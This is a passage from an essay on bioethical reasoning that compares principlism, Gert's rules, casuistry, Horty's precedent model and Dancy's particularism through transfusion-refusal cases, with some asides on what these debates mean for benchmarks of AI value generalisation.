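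Clouser and Gert see the principles as headings for loosely related things worth considering. The headings seem to work in easy cases, where people already know what to do. In hard cases, Clouser, Gert and a co-author write, "when guidance is needed, they are of no use".

Clouser and Gert's prime example is justice. The principle is that people should distribute things fairly, but it includes no account of what fairness is. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a scarce drug and two patients who need it, one sicker and the other more likely to recover. The hospital's ethics committee already knows that it faces a question about distribution, and the principle of justice doesn't help it choose, because supporters of either patient can cite the principle.

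They object that beneficence combines what morality requires with what it only encourages. Clouser, Gert and Culver call the requirements moral rules and the encouragements moral ideals. Morality encourages people to work for Oxfam, for instance, but nobody does wrong by choosing another job. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert explains the difference by what people can do. A person can obey "do not kill" toward everyone at all times, even while asleep, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain. It therefore makes sense to punish unjustified violations of a rule, but not failures to follow an ideal. A doctor acts from beneficence both when treating a patient's infection and when staying an extra hour to keep a lonely patient company, but would wrong the patient only by leaving the infection untreated.

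The three critics argued that respect for autonomy has the same fault. The principle covers both the rules against deceiving and coercing patients and the open-ended aim of helping patients deliberate well. They did not think specification could repair this, because different hospitals can narrow the same principle in different ways, so nobody can know in advance what it requires.

### Gert's rules and his two-step procedure

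Gert begins with five harms that all rational people want to avoid unless they have a reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five of his ten rules forbid causing these harms. The other five forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty, by which Gert means what a person's job or role requires. Breaking one of these rules usually causes harm, and harm always follows when people in general ignore them. His moral ideals encourage people to prevent the same five harms.

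People may break any of the rules if they have an adequate justification, and Gert offers two steps for deciding whether they do. The first is to describe the violation by answering ten questions, which pick out its morally relevant features. Two violations are of the same kind only if all ten answers match. For a transfusion given to each of the two patients discussed earlier, plausible answers would be:

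| Gert's question | Conscious patient who refuses | Unconscious patient with a vague, ten-year-old card |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule does the act break? | "Do not deprive of freedom", which covers being acted upon | The same rule, if the patient still objects to blood |
| Which harms does it cause, avoid or prevent? | Causes loss of freedom and mental pain; prevents death | Prevents death; may cause distress later |
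| What does the person harmed believe and want? | He understands the danger and refuses | Nobody knows |
| Does either party have special duties to the other? | Yes, the team has a duty of care | Yes, the same duty |
| Which goods does it gain? | None beyond survival | None beyond survival |
| Does it prevent someone from breaking a rule? | No | No |
| Does it punish someone for breaking a rule? | No | No |
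| Is there a morally better alternative? | No, the team has tried the others | Perhaps, if there is time to find relatives |
| Is it intentional, or only done knowingly? | Intentional | Intentional |
| Is it an emergency? | Yes | Yes |

Gert's questions, unlike the principle labels, distinguish the two cases, mainly at the third row. They also require the team to ask whether leaving the conscious patient untreated would break a rule. For most people, preventing death is only an ideal, but treating patients is part of a doctor's job, so withholding blood might count as neglecting a duty. Gert's answer would depend on whether that duty extends to a competent adult who refuses treatment. He holds that no job can create a duty to do what every informed, impartial and rational person would find unacceptable.

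The second step is to compare what would happen if everyone knew this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew it was not. Gert uses this publicity requirement to rule out special exceptions. A researcher might gain useful data by lying to a volunteer, but could hardly want everyone to know that such lies are allowed, since people would stop trusting researchers.

If everyone knew that doctors could transfuse competent adults by force to save their lives, some patients would survive who would otherwise have died. But every adult would also know that a clear refusal gives no protection in an emergency, and some would avoid hospitals. Annoni notes that the description of a case must not depend on beliefs that only some people hold, so the religious doctrine about blood is left out. The case is then an informed refusal of life-saving treatment, and a permission to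 override it would also cover a forced amputation. Most impartial people would probably reject that permission. They might well allow doctors to treat the unconscious patient, because many people with vague old cards would want treatment and anyone who still objects can carry a clear and current document.

Gert's procedure gives the same verdicts as specification, but it doesn't make them certain. He accepts that informed, impartial people may rank harms differently. In his example of a speed limit, they disagree about whether fewer deaths and injuries are worth a small loss of freedom for millions of drivers. Someone who considers death far worse than any loss of freedom could favor publicly allowing the forced transfusion, and Gert's procedure couldn't prove them wrong. Rules therefore also face Tomlinson's difficulty about where the weights come from. The procedure does make judgments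 more consistent, because anyone who favors the violation must favor it in every case with the same answers to the ten questions, including cases where they are the patient.

### How principlists replied

Beauchamp replied in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994) that he and Childress had insisted on specific rules since their first edition. He thought Gert's rules seemed to give more guidance only because they were worded more specifically. He also thought no list of rules or principles could anticipate every conflict, and he rejected the demand for a single unified theory behind the list. By their eighth edition, Beauchamp and Childress had largely conceded the point about headings. They wrote that until people interpret and specify the principles, "it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme".

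Beauchamp and Childress rejected the criticism of beneficence, arguing that ordinary morality requires some beneficent acts and that Gert himself recognized a duty to help when a child collapses in one's arms. Annoni finds this unconvincing because Gert treated such rescues as a single exception, justified because the rescuer gives up very little and the child benefits enormously. The stronger reply is that doctors have a duty to help their patients that strangers do not have. Clouser, Gert and Culver acknowledged that Beauchamp and Childress might sometimes be grouping the duties of health workers, and Annoni thinks this concession undermines the criticism, at least within medicine.

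It also exposes a weakness in Gert's own list. "Do your duty" does not specify a doctor's duties, so someone has to fill them in from medical practice and the law, much as a principlist fills in beneficence. Of the ten rules, this one looks most like a heading, and doctors need it most often.

The ethicist Andrew Lustig defended principlism on similar lines in the early 1990s. He agreed that Beauchamp and Childress's reliance on Ross's intuitionism was a problem but denied that the critics had made a compelling case against the pair's method. He also judged Gert's theory seriously incomplete and unable to give coherent conclusions about active euthanasia and paternalism. The second charge applies to forced transfusion, which is a case of paternalism. That charge is fair if a theory must produce one answer to such cases, but Gert claimed only that his system separates acceptable answers from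 unacceptable ones.

Beauchamp and Childress incorporated much of the criticism into later editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The first edition had a chart with arrows running from ethical theories to principles, then to rules, then to judgments about cases. The philosopher John Arras describes in *Methods in Bioethics* (2017) how they gave up this one-way picture, adopted specification, and made the common morality their foundation. Clouser, Gert and Culver found the appeal to common morality ironic, because they had already been using it to criticize principlism.

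Arras doubts that the new foundation settles much. One person may specify "do not kill" with an exception for dying patients who ask for death, while another rejects that exception because a permissive policy might have bad effects. Both can trace their view to the same norm. But "do not kill" is also the first of Gert's rules, so moving from principles to rules doesn't avoid the problem.

### When a rule's wording and purpose diverge

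Before people can decide whether a violation is justified, they have to agree that the act violates the rule. In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated how people decide this, using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart argued that the rule's words have a settled core of meaning, so people may disagree about bicycles and roller skates, but they can see without moral reasoning that the rule forbids an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it will not run anyone over, and Fuller thought that people could apply the rule only by considering its purpose.

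Medical rules raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to transfuse blood into any patient who has refused it, to protect patients' decisions about their own bodies. A surgeon would break the rule as worded by returning such a patient's own blood to her during an operation, even if she had asked for this and it respected her decision. Yet a doctor could comply with the wording while defeating the rule's purpose, by exaggerating the risks to frighten a patient into withdrawing a refusal.

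Experimenters presented conflicts of this kind to 200 volunteers, most of them Brazilian. The volunteers read about four rules banning shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and cellphones in class. The experimenters independently varied whether an act broke a rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. For example, wearing brand-new, clean shoes in the house broke only the wording, while walking in with muddy bare feet defeated only the purpose. The estimated probability that a volunteer would call an act a violation was 0.62 when it broke only the wording and 0.22 when it defeated only the purpose. This supports Hart, although the volunteers were far from unanimous that breaking only the wording was a violation.

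People's judgments about whether a rule was violated depended on what else they were asked. The volunteers had also rated whether each act broke the rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. In a follow-up with 364 people, the experimenters asked only some of them whether the person in the story was morally to blame. Those who were asked about blame agreed more strongly that a breach of wording alone was a violation (4.58 on a seven-point scale) than that a breach of purpose alone was (3.45). Among those who were not asked, the two averages were nearly equal (3.46 and 3.54). The experimenters suggest that people who can express their moral disapproval separately then read the rule more literally. A test designer who asks raters whether an option "violates the rule against deception" could therefore get different labels depending on the other questions on the form.

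Other findings show a divided public. *Rule is a dual character concept* (da Franca Couto Fernandes de Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen, 2023) reports that when someone blamelessly breaks the letter of a rule, about half of participants say the person violated the rule. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports that people in 15 countries mostly put a rule's letter above its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries.

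Gert expected disagreement about whether an act counts as killing or deceiving. His remedy is to compare the consequences of publicly adopting each interpretation, though he concedes that impartial people will sometimes still disagree. The remedy is reasonable, but it relies on the purpose of the rules as well as their wording, because it chooses between interpretations by how much harm each would cause. Keulartz classes Gert's account as a form of rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their results. A model that learned only the wording of Gert's rules would lack the harder part of his system, which is deciding how to interpret them.

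### What two "justice" options have in common

Even so, a rule identifies a kind of act. If a user keeps rejecting assistants that deceive people, a model can check for deception in a new setting, though some cases will be disputed. Clouser and Gert's critique implies that the label "justice" may not identify a kind of act in this way. Suppose a user has chosen one policy that gives a scarce drug to the sickest patients and another that divides vaccine doses equally between regions. A labeler can tag both choices "justice". If the next choice is between equal shares of a treatment and priority for the sickest, the label fits both options. The earlier choices both concern distributing medical resources, but they give no consistent rule for doing so. The four accounts of justice that Zhao and colleagues separated make this possible.

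Beneficence labels would also hide whether users regard extra help as a kindness or as something the assistant owes. A user who chooses an assistant that volunteers such help could hold either view, so a model that has learned only "beneficence" cannot predict whether that user would accept an assistant that sometimes leaves it out.

Beauchamp and Childress can accept most of this, because their dispute with Clouser and Gert is about what people should add to a principle, and a bare label adds nothing. The argument shows only that two options with the same label may share no basis for generalization. A designer can avoid the problem by using one account of justice throughout, and the one-line definitions in the Deep Value Benchmark are a start.

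The critique also suggests that models should carry over a value more reliably when its definition resembles a rule. The benchmark's results offer little support for this. Fidelity, which the benchmark defines much like Gert's rule against deceiving, was among the values that models followed least. This is weak evidence against Clouser and Gert, because the options described policies of honesty rather than particular deceptions.

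## The case for cases: casuistry and precedent

Principles and rules are both general, so anyone who relies on them still has to work out what they imply for a particular patient. Casuists instead start from particular cases whose verdicts hardly anyone doubts, and judge new cases by how closely they resemble the old ones. Much of the modern interest in this method comes from two men who worked on the national commission behind the Belmont Report and came to think that its members had reasoned this way.

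### What the commissioners agreed on

Albert Jonsen, then a Catholic priest and a professor of medical ethics, was one of the commission's eleven members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. Toulmin noticed that the commissioners usually agreed on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones, but "could not agree why they agreed about it" (quoted in Benjamin 1995, *The Value of Consensus*). Catholics cited Catholic principles, and humanists cited humanist ones.

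Jonsen and Toulmin built on this observation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In a passage that Reichlin (2026) quotes in *Etica dei principi?*, they wrote that the commissioners' certainty lay in a shared sense of what was at stake in particular kinds of situation. Because the commissioners were surer of their verdicts than of the principles that supposedly supported them, Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' confidence could not have come from the principles.

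But the commissioners did not always agree on cases. In *Children and Clinical Research*, a talk to a later national council on bioethics, Beauchamp (2006) recalled that they were stuck for about a year on how much risk researchers could impose on children who stood to gain nothing from a study. They eventually allowed slightly more than minimal risk, provided that the procedures resembled ones the children had already experienced and the study was likely to produce important knowledge about the children's own condition. Two of the eleven commissioners dissented, complaining that the majority had only a utilitarian justification. On this question, then, the commissioners disagreed about principles as well as about what to permit.

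The commissioners did agree on the labels. In *Tom Beauchamp*, an interview that the US health department (HHS) recorded in 2004, Beauchamp remembered "complete agreement" that respect for persons, beneficence and justice should structure the commission's thinking. But when he joined the staff to write the report and asked what the three principles meant, the staff director said he wasn't sure, and wasn't sure that the commission was either. The commissioners therefore agreed on the names of the principles and on most of their recommendations, but had no shared account of how the principles led to the recommendations.

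This is good evidence that people can agree on detailed verdicts without agreeing on a moral theory, but weaker evidence that they do so by comparing cases. The commissioners all had principles, and different principles can support the same recommendation, which Benjamin, borrowing a term from Rawls, calls an overlapping consensus. Some commissioners may also have compromised, endorsing a recommendation for the group's sake while privately preferring another. And most of their agreements were about policies for whole classes of research, with conditions for studies on children that read much like a specified norm.

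Jonsen gave HHS a better example in his interview that year. Some research offers a child no benefit and carries more than minimal risk, but seems justified by an urgent need, as research on preventing polio once did. Jonsen said the commission had no general answer for such research, and that people would have to wait for the actual situation and then consider its urgency and the likelihood of benefits and harms. He compared this to the way courts settle conflicts between the rights in the Bill of Rights, which nobody has ranked in advance.

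### From paradigm cases to harder ones

Catholic theologians, especially Jesuits, practiced casuistry in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to settle "cases of conscience", in which rules against lying or killing conflicted or were hard to apply. Critics such as Blaise Pascal gave casuistry its bad name by accusing the Jesuits of finding an excuse for almost anything. Jonsen and Toulmin thought such excuses were an abuse of a sound method.

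Casuistry starts from paradigm cases, which are clear enough to serve as fixed points. Jonsen and Toulmin had in mind typical examples of cruelty, kindness or lying, which even a small child can recognize. In bioethics the paradigms are often famous scandals or court cases. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Arras mentions the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the case of Karen Quinlan, a permanently unconscious woman whose father won the right to have doctors withdraw her ventilator.

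A paradigm usually comes with a maxim, a short saying that captures why the verdict is clear, such as "a competent adult may refuse treatment". A casuist facing a new case first establishes who is involved, what they want, how much is at stake and for how long. The casuist then asks which paradigm the case most resembles, and whether the resemblance is close enough to justify the same verdict. The more the case differs from the paradigm, the less weight the maxim carries, until it no longer applies and the casuist has to look for another paradigm.

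The conscious patient who refuses blood can be one paradigm case. Another is a stranger who arrives unconscious and bleeding after a road accident, with no documents or relatives. Everyone would give the stranger blood, and the maxim might be "in an emergency, treat first".

The unconscious patient with a vague, ten-year-old card falls between these two cases. This case is less clear than the conscious patient's because nobody can ask what the patient wants now, the card may not cover this situation, and the patient may have changed religion in ten years. Only the card separates this patient from the stranger, so a casuist would probably transfuse, though less confidently than for the stranger. If the patient had signed the card last month, in front of a doctor, and had written that blood was unacceptable even to save life, the case would be much closer to the conscious patient's. The verdict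 changes somewhere between the two cards, and a casuist does not have to say exactly where.

Now suppose a mother refuses blood for her four-year-old son. A good comparison is a parent who won't let doctors give insulin to a diabetic child, which nearly everyone regards as neglect. The conscious patient's refusal is a worse comparison. The mother is also a competent adult who understands the danger, and she may give the same religious reason in the same words, but her son is the one who will die. The team should therefore transfuse. Specification and balancing gave much the same verdict. A casuist could also place other cases between the boy and the conscious adult, according to how closely they resemble each. A sixteen-year-old who understands the danger and shares the mother's faith would fall somewhere in the middle, where neither paradigm gives much confidence.

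In a third variant, the patient is pregnant. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses should have the same right as other adult Witnesses to refuse a life-saving transfusion. Some members thought pregnancy did not reduce a woman's right to control her own body. Some doctors saw the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept the refusal. The committee changed its mind repeatedly, then gave up on guidelines for these patients. It only described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

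A casuist can reply that the method should give little confidence when a case is about equally close to two paradigms. That is reasonable, but it weakens the lesson of the national commission. The commissioners agreed on recommendations while differing about principles, but the hospital committee's members could list the principles together and still not agree on the case.

### Horty's model of precedent

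"Likeness" and "distance" are metaphors, and two people can easily mean different things by them. Judges in common-law countries have a similar problem, because they must follow earlier decisions in cases that are never quite identical to the one they are deciding. In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) formalizes how earlier decisions constrain later ones, using what he calls the reason model, which doesn't measure likeness.

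In the book's *Introduction*, Horty illustrates the problem with two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Jo lets nine-year-old Emma stay up to watch television, and gives Emma's age as the reason. Emma has done her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. The next day Jack refuses the same request from Max, who is twelve and has finished neither. Max complains that children of nine or over are now allowed to stay up. Jack can answer that Emma had done her homework, but he can't cite Max's unfinished dinner, because Emma hadn't finished hers either and Jo treated her age as more important.

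*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a compact definition of the model. A precedent has three parts:

c = (s, X, x)

Here s is the set of factors in the case, meaning facts that each favor one side, and x is the side that won. X is the reason for the decision, which consists of those factors on the winning side that the judge considered sufficient. If L is the set of all factors in s that favored the losing side, then the decision ranks X above L:

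X > L

It also ranks any reason that includes all of X above any reason made up only of factors in L. A later decision may not reverse any of these rankings.

Suppose a hospital committee has decided one transfusion case. The patient's refusal was clear, current and in writing. Against it, the patient would die without blood and had young children. The committee respected the refusal because it was clear and current. Two more patients then arrive:

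| Case | Factors for respecting the refusal | Factors for transfusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided case | clear, current, written | fatal, young children | Respect, because clear and current |
| Patient with no document | clear, current | fatal | Forced: respect |
| Patient under family pressure | clear, current | fatal, pressure | Open |

The committee has to respect the refusal of the patient with no document. To transfuse, it would have to rank "fatal" above "clear and current", but it has already ranked "clear and current" above "fatal" and "young children" together, and therefore above "fatal" alone.

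The other patient's relatives have been pressing him to refuse, and the committee has never had to weigh pressure before. It could rank "fatal and pressure" above "clear and current", or the reverse, without contradicting itself. It may transfuse because the patient will otherwise die and his relatives have pressed him, but not for the first reason alone, which it has already decided is not enough. Either ranking will bind the committee in later cases.

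Horty also describes an *a fortiori* model, in which a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one. The patient with no document lacks the written refusal that helped the earlier patient, so under this model the committee would be free to transfuse him. The same verdict constrains more future cases when people know the reason for it. A list of a user's past choices, such as the one the Deep Value Benchmark gives to a model, contains verdicts without reasons.

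In an earlier article, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argued that courts are best seen as building a shared ranking of reasons, piece by piece, in response to particular circumstances. This partly answers Tomlinson's question about where the weights come from. The committee ranks a clear and current refusal above the risk of death for a patient with young children, and can cite the decision in which it did so, without ever ranking autonomy against beneficence. The model does not explain why that first decision was right.

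Decisions can also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins a case and another loses despite having more favorable facts. Both precedents can then apply to a third case, with opposite results. The paper's remedy is to consider when each case was decided and how the deciding courts are related in the hierarchy. When a person's past choices conflict, there is no court hierarchy to rank them, although the more recent choice may be the better guide.

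In Horty's model, unlike in casuistry, a precedent either binds or doesn't. The decision about the man with young children leaves the committee free to decide either way about the patient with the vague old card, because that patient's refusal is neither clear nor current. A casuist would still learn something from comparing the two cases. Later chapters of Horty's book reduce this difference by adding precedents that persuade without binding and features that come in degrees. The basic model also assumes that each factor always favors the same side, which holists about reasons deny.

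### What makes two cases alike

Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, and Arras's main objection is that comparing them does not show which resemblances matter. The mother and the conscious patient have the same religion, and both clearly refuse and understand the danger. A casuist sets these similarities aside because the life at stake is not the mother's own. Arras argues that people need principles or maxims, or at least some background moral outlook, to guide their comparisons.

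Casuists have disagreed about the role of principles. Toulmin held that principles justify nothing and serve mainly as reminders of what mattered in past decisions. Jonsen gave them a larger role. On his account, a paradigm is a case to which a principle applies especially clearly, and the principle helps explain which features of the case are relevant.

Toulmin has a better defense than Arras allows. A principlist also has to recognize, without a further principle, that a forced transfusion is a matter of autonomy. If every judgment of relevance needed a principle, applying that principle would need another, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to see some relevant features directly, and children seem to learn what cruelty is from examples long before they can define it.

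This defeats the claim that a principle always has to come first, but it gives less support to the claim that principles justify nothing. When the team explains to the mother why it will not follow her refusal, it will say something like "this is your son's life, not yours", which applies to every other parent as well. The team owes her a justification, and "the facts seemed to add up that way" would not be one, even if, as Toulmin could say, the team reached the verdict before it found the generalization. Arras similarly argues that a feature that decided one case should count in the next, other things being equal, and that people can appeal to this consistency when they argue with someone who disagrees.

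Horty's model has the same problem, since somebody has to choose the factors and assign each one to a side before any ranking can begin. If nobody on the hospital committee had thought of family pressure as a factor, the pressured patient would have looked like the patient with no document, and the model would have required the committee to respect his refusal.

Tomlinson argued in 1994 that casuistry has some of the same weaknesses as methods based on principles. The pregnant patient, for example, is a competent adult refusing treatment for herself, like the conscious patient, but someone else may die as a result, as in the case of the four-year-old's mother. Deciding which resemblance matters more is very close to balancing, and the paradigms don't supply the weights.

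### Whether settled cases entrench mistakes

Arras has also questioned whether casuists can criticize the society whose settled cases they rely on. In the early 1960s, most American doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A careful casuist of that time could have taken this practice as a paradigm and reasoned from it to hiding other diagnoses. In Horty's model, too, the first committee to face a conflict sets a ranking for later ones. Horty allows for overruling a precedent, but no one can tell from consistency alone that the precedent was a mistake.

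The national commission's own work gives this worry some support. Its members had in mind Tuskegee, the Nazi experiments and other scandals in which researchers had exploited people who could not protect themselves. Beauchamp, who called the commission "lopsided", told HHS that its reports and transcripts describe being a research subject as a burden in hundreds of places, and that he could not recall them ever presenting it as a benefit. When the AIDS epidemic came, patients demanded places in drug trials because they had no other way to get treatment, and paradigms drawn from Tuskegee were a poor guide to what those patients were owed.

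Casuists can answer that the commission's principles did not prevent this mistake, and that people corrected it by paying attention to a new kind of case. The scandals had shaped the principle of justice as well as the verdicts. Justice was on the commission's list from the start, but Jonsen told HHS that the Belmont Report applied it only to the selection of research subjects, because that was where the commissioners had seen abuse.

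That is a strong reply, but principles keep one advantage. Justice is broad enough that an AIDS patient could also call unfair exclusion from a trial unjust, even if the commission had not thought of it. Someone reasoning only from Tuskegee would have had to notice that the new patients differed from the old victims and explain why the difference mattered.

### Casuistry against specification

In 2000, the bioethicist Carson Strong compared specified principlism with casuistry. He complained that defenders of specified principlism had never shown it resolving detailed clinical cases. When he applied it to such cases himself, he found it gave no practical help. He also rejected their arguments that it was superior to casuistry.

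Strong's version of casuistry has more structure than Jonsen and Toulmin's. He lists the morally relevant ways in which cases of a given type can differ. For each option, he looks for a paradigm case in which that option would clearly be right, then asks which paradigm the present case most resembles in the respects he listed. For a patient who has refused blood, the list might include how clear the refusal is, how old it is, whether the patient can still be asked, and whose life is at risk.

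This looks a good deal like specification, since anyone who has finished the comparison could rewrite it as a norm of respecting refusals that are clear, recent and made by the person whose life is at risk. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* (2011) defends specification against Strong in a similar way, arguing that his casuistry closely resembles it in structure and function. The article concludes that applied ethics needs specification or a closely related way of identifying the relevant facts, and that Beauchamp and Childress should defend the method more vigorously. Beauchamp replied to Strong in 2000, and had already called casuistry one of principlism's "alleged competitors" in the title of a 1995 article.

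If the similarity is as close as the 2011 defense suggests, then Strong's complaint about practical help applies to his own method too, because someone still has to decide which differences to list and how much each one counts. But the two methods can give different results when a case has a feature nobody expected. For example, the patient whose relatives pressed him to refuse still satisfies the norm above, so someone who follows the norm as written will let him die. A casuist who compares him with the original conscious patient is more likely to notice the pressure, because looking for differences is part of the method. The specifier can add a clause about pressure once somebody has raised it. The norm's advantage is that patients can know in advance which refusals doctors will respect, which is harder to tell from a set of comparisons.

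Some writers think that casuistry and principlism were never far apart. Beauchamp told HHS that he, Jonsen and Toulmin spent a day together on the final text of the Belmont Report until they agreed on every word. The older casuists also relied on general norms, mostly interpreting religious rules that they already accepted. As Reichlin shows, Beauchamp and Childress moved toward the casuists from their fourth edition (1994) onward, although Childress maintains that they had always seen principles and cases as correcting each other.

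Horty's work offers a formal parallel. Many legal theorists think that judges follow precedent by amending rules. On this view, Jo made a rule that children of nine or over may stay up, and Jack added "unless they have failed to complete their homework". A later judge may only narrow an earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the verdicts that relied on it. Horty proves that this way of amending rules is equivalent to his way of ranking reasons, so people who store their past decisions as rules can face exactly the same constraints as people who store them as ranked cases. The proof concerns legal rules and does not carry over directly to moral specification. Richardson, for example, might not have accepted Jack's exception as a specification.

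Principlists and casuists still disagree about what is most certain in ethics. Beauchamp and Childress agreed with the casuists in 2019 that people are often surer of a judgment about a case than of a moral theory. But they considered the principles and rules at the center of the common morality most certain, whereas Jonsen and Toulmin had thought this of judgments about cases. The two sides would probably treat the conscious patient the same way. They are more likely to disagree about the pregnant patient, where a principlist can be certain that both autonomy and avoiding harm matter, but a casuist has no equally certain case to start from.

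## The case for reasons: why the same consideration can count differently

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks a fact can count for an act in one situation, against it in another, and not at all in a third. He calls this view holism about reasons. It conflicts with Horty's basic model of precedent, in which a fact that favors one side in one case favors it in every case.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, quote Dancy's example of an act that is against the law. Usually that is a reason not to do it. But if the law governs a part of private life that it should leave alone, the act's illegality can be a reason to do it, as a protest. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, paraphrases two more of Dancy's cases. Truthfulness normally counts in favor of an answer, but not when a Gestapo agent is asking. Having borrowed something is normally a reason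 to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it.

Holists explain such changes by separating a reason from the background conditions that let it count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humor is a reason to make the remark, but it counts only because the audience will enjoy it, so the audience's receptiveness is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, the offense may be a defeater, meaning that the humor doesn't count at all rather than being outweighed. A gloomy mood in the room can be an intensifier, which makes the humor count for more, and other facts can be attenuators, which make it count for less.

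In the transfusion case, the patient's refusal is the reason to withhold blood. His competence is an enabler rather than a second reason, because most patients who accept transfusions are competent too. A refusal could even be a reason to transfuse sooner. If a patient agreed to a transfusion an hour ago and now refuses it in confused, rambling speech, his refusal may be a sign that blood loss is affecting his brain.

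Dancy concludes that no principle can fix in advance which way a fact will count, and that nobody can safely infer how a reason will count in a new case from how it counted in earlier ones. This position, moral particularism, threatens tests of value generalization more seriously than anything in casuistry does, because casuists expect a settled case to support the same verdict in a similar one. Particularists warn that one further fact might reverse the effect of everything the two cases share.

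But particularism does not follow from holism. Holism is the claim that any fact that is a reason in one case could count differently in another. A principle can allow for that by stating the conditions under which the fact counts. On one reading, Kant held a principle of this kind, in which the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor when the happiness is compatible with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replied that if holism were true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists, the philosophers who defend principles, answer that this depends on what goodness and rightness are, which holism leaves open.

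*Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2018) discusses a weaker particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems closer to what most people believe. Few would say that an animal's suffering ever counts in favor of causing it, but many would accept Dancy's example about unjust laws. If the weaker view is right, a test designer has to find out which kind of consideration a label stands for.

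### Kagan's additive fallacy

A fact that always counts in the same direction may still make more difference in some cases than in others. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that are alike in every other respect. *The Significance of Value Additivity* discusses a pair from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

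Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called this style of reasoning a contrast argument. He objected to its assumption that each factor adds the same amount to the moral total in every case. If factors can combine in other ways, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter in Rachels's cases but still matter a great deal in others.

A small example shows how adding can go wrong. Suppose the reason to respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion has a strength of 20 when the refusal is unclear and the patient doesn't understand the danger. Its strength doubles if the refusal is clear, and doubles again if the patient understands the danger. The reason to save the patient's life has a strength of 70.

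| Refusal | Actual strength | Strength found by adding | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clear nor informed | 20 | 20 | Transfuse |
| Clear only | 40 | 40 | Transfuse |
| Informed only | 40 | 40 | Transfuse |
| Clear and informed | 80 | 60 | Respect the refusal |

Someone who compared the first patient with each of the next two would find that clarity and understanding each add 20. They would then predict 60 for the last patient and wrongly transfuse him. The error comes from treating the size of each contribution as fixed. This is not one of Dancy's reversals, because neither clarity nor understanding ever favors transfusing.

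A defender of adding could still reach these four verdicts by giving clarity and understanding 30 points each, so that the last refusal scores 80. But if the danger were less serious and the reason to treat had a strength of only 45, a clear but uninformed refusal would score 50 and outweigh that reason, even though the refusal's actual strength is 40.

In other cases, no weights give the right verdicts. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling imagines a bomb with one switch in London and one in Chicago, which explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and two villains who don't know about each other each plan to flip one. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two villains' success as reasons to panic, and let each villain's failure have the opposite weight. Nobody should panic if both succeed, so w₁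 + w₂ < 0, or if both fail, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

Additivists can answer that this example misidentifies the reason. People should panic because the bomb will go off, and the villains' movements matter only as causes of that. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, similarly defends adding for things that people want for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. The answer works well for the bomb example. For the patient, an additivist could say that there is only one reason, a clear and informed decision, with a strength of 80. But then the designer of a test has to identify the basic reasons before adding anything, and these are unlikely to be the four principles of medical ethics.

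### Whether anyone could finish specifying a principle

In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, the philosopher Timothy Furlan argues that nobody could finish writing all these conditions and interactions into the norm, as a principlist might hope to do. According to the uncodifiability thesis, no finite set of rules captures how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones. His example is kindness. Lending someone money can be kind, and so can refusing. Someone who didn't know what kindness was could study a long list of kind acts, described in purely physical and psychological terms, and still not know how to continue the list.

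The specified norm about refusals of blood, for example, had no clause about pressure from relatives. Adding one would still not cover a patient whose interpreter mistranslated the doctor's question, or one who wrongly believes that a synthetic substitute is available. Furlan thinks the facts that could defeat or support a reason are potentially infinite in number and combination, so a finite principle cannot allow for all of them.

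He adds that a complete set of specified principles would be useless even if someone could write it. He compares it to the 70,000-page US tax code. Nobody could teach such a set, its clauses would conflict, and people would need further rules for applying it. A principlist can shorten the principles by writing "other things being normal", but that brings back the vagueness that specification was meant to remove.

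The argument from infinity doesn't establish the thesis, because a finite rule can sort infinitely many cases, as the rule for even numbers does. Furlan would have to show that the relevant facts combine without any statable pattern. The comparison with the tax code is more persuasive, but only against someone who wants a complete code, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that specification has to stop somewhere. Furlan replies that it is hard to find a stopping place once the process has started. Yet hospitals routinely stop specifying, usually when the remaining exceptions are rare enough to leave to the staff. The thesis therefore gives a reason to expect gaps in any specified norm, but not to do without specified norms.

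### How generalists reply

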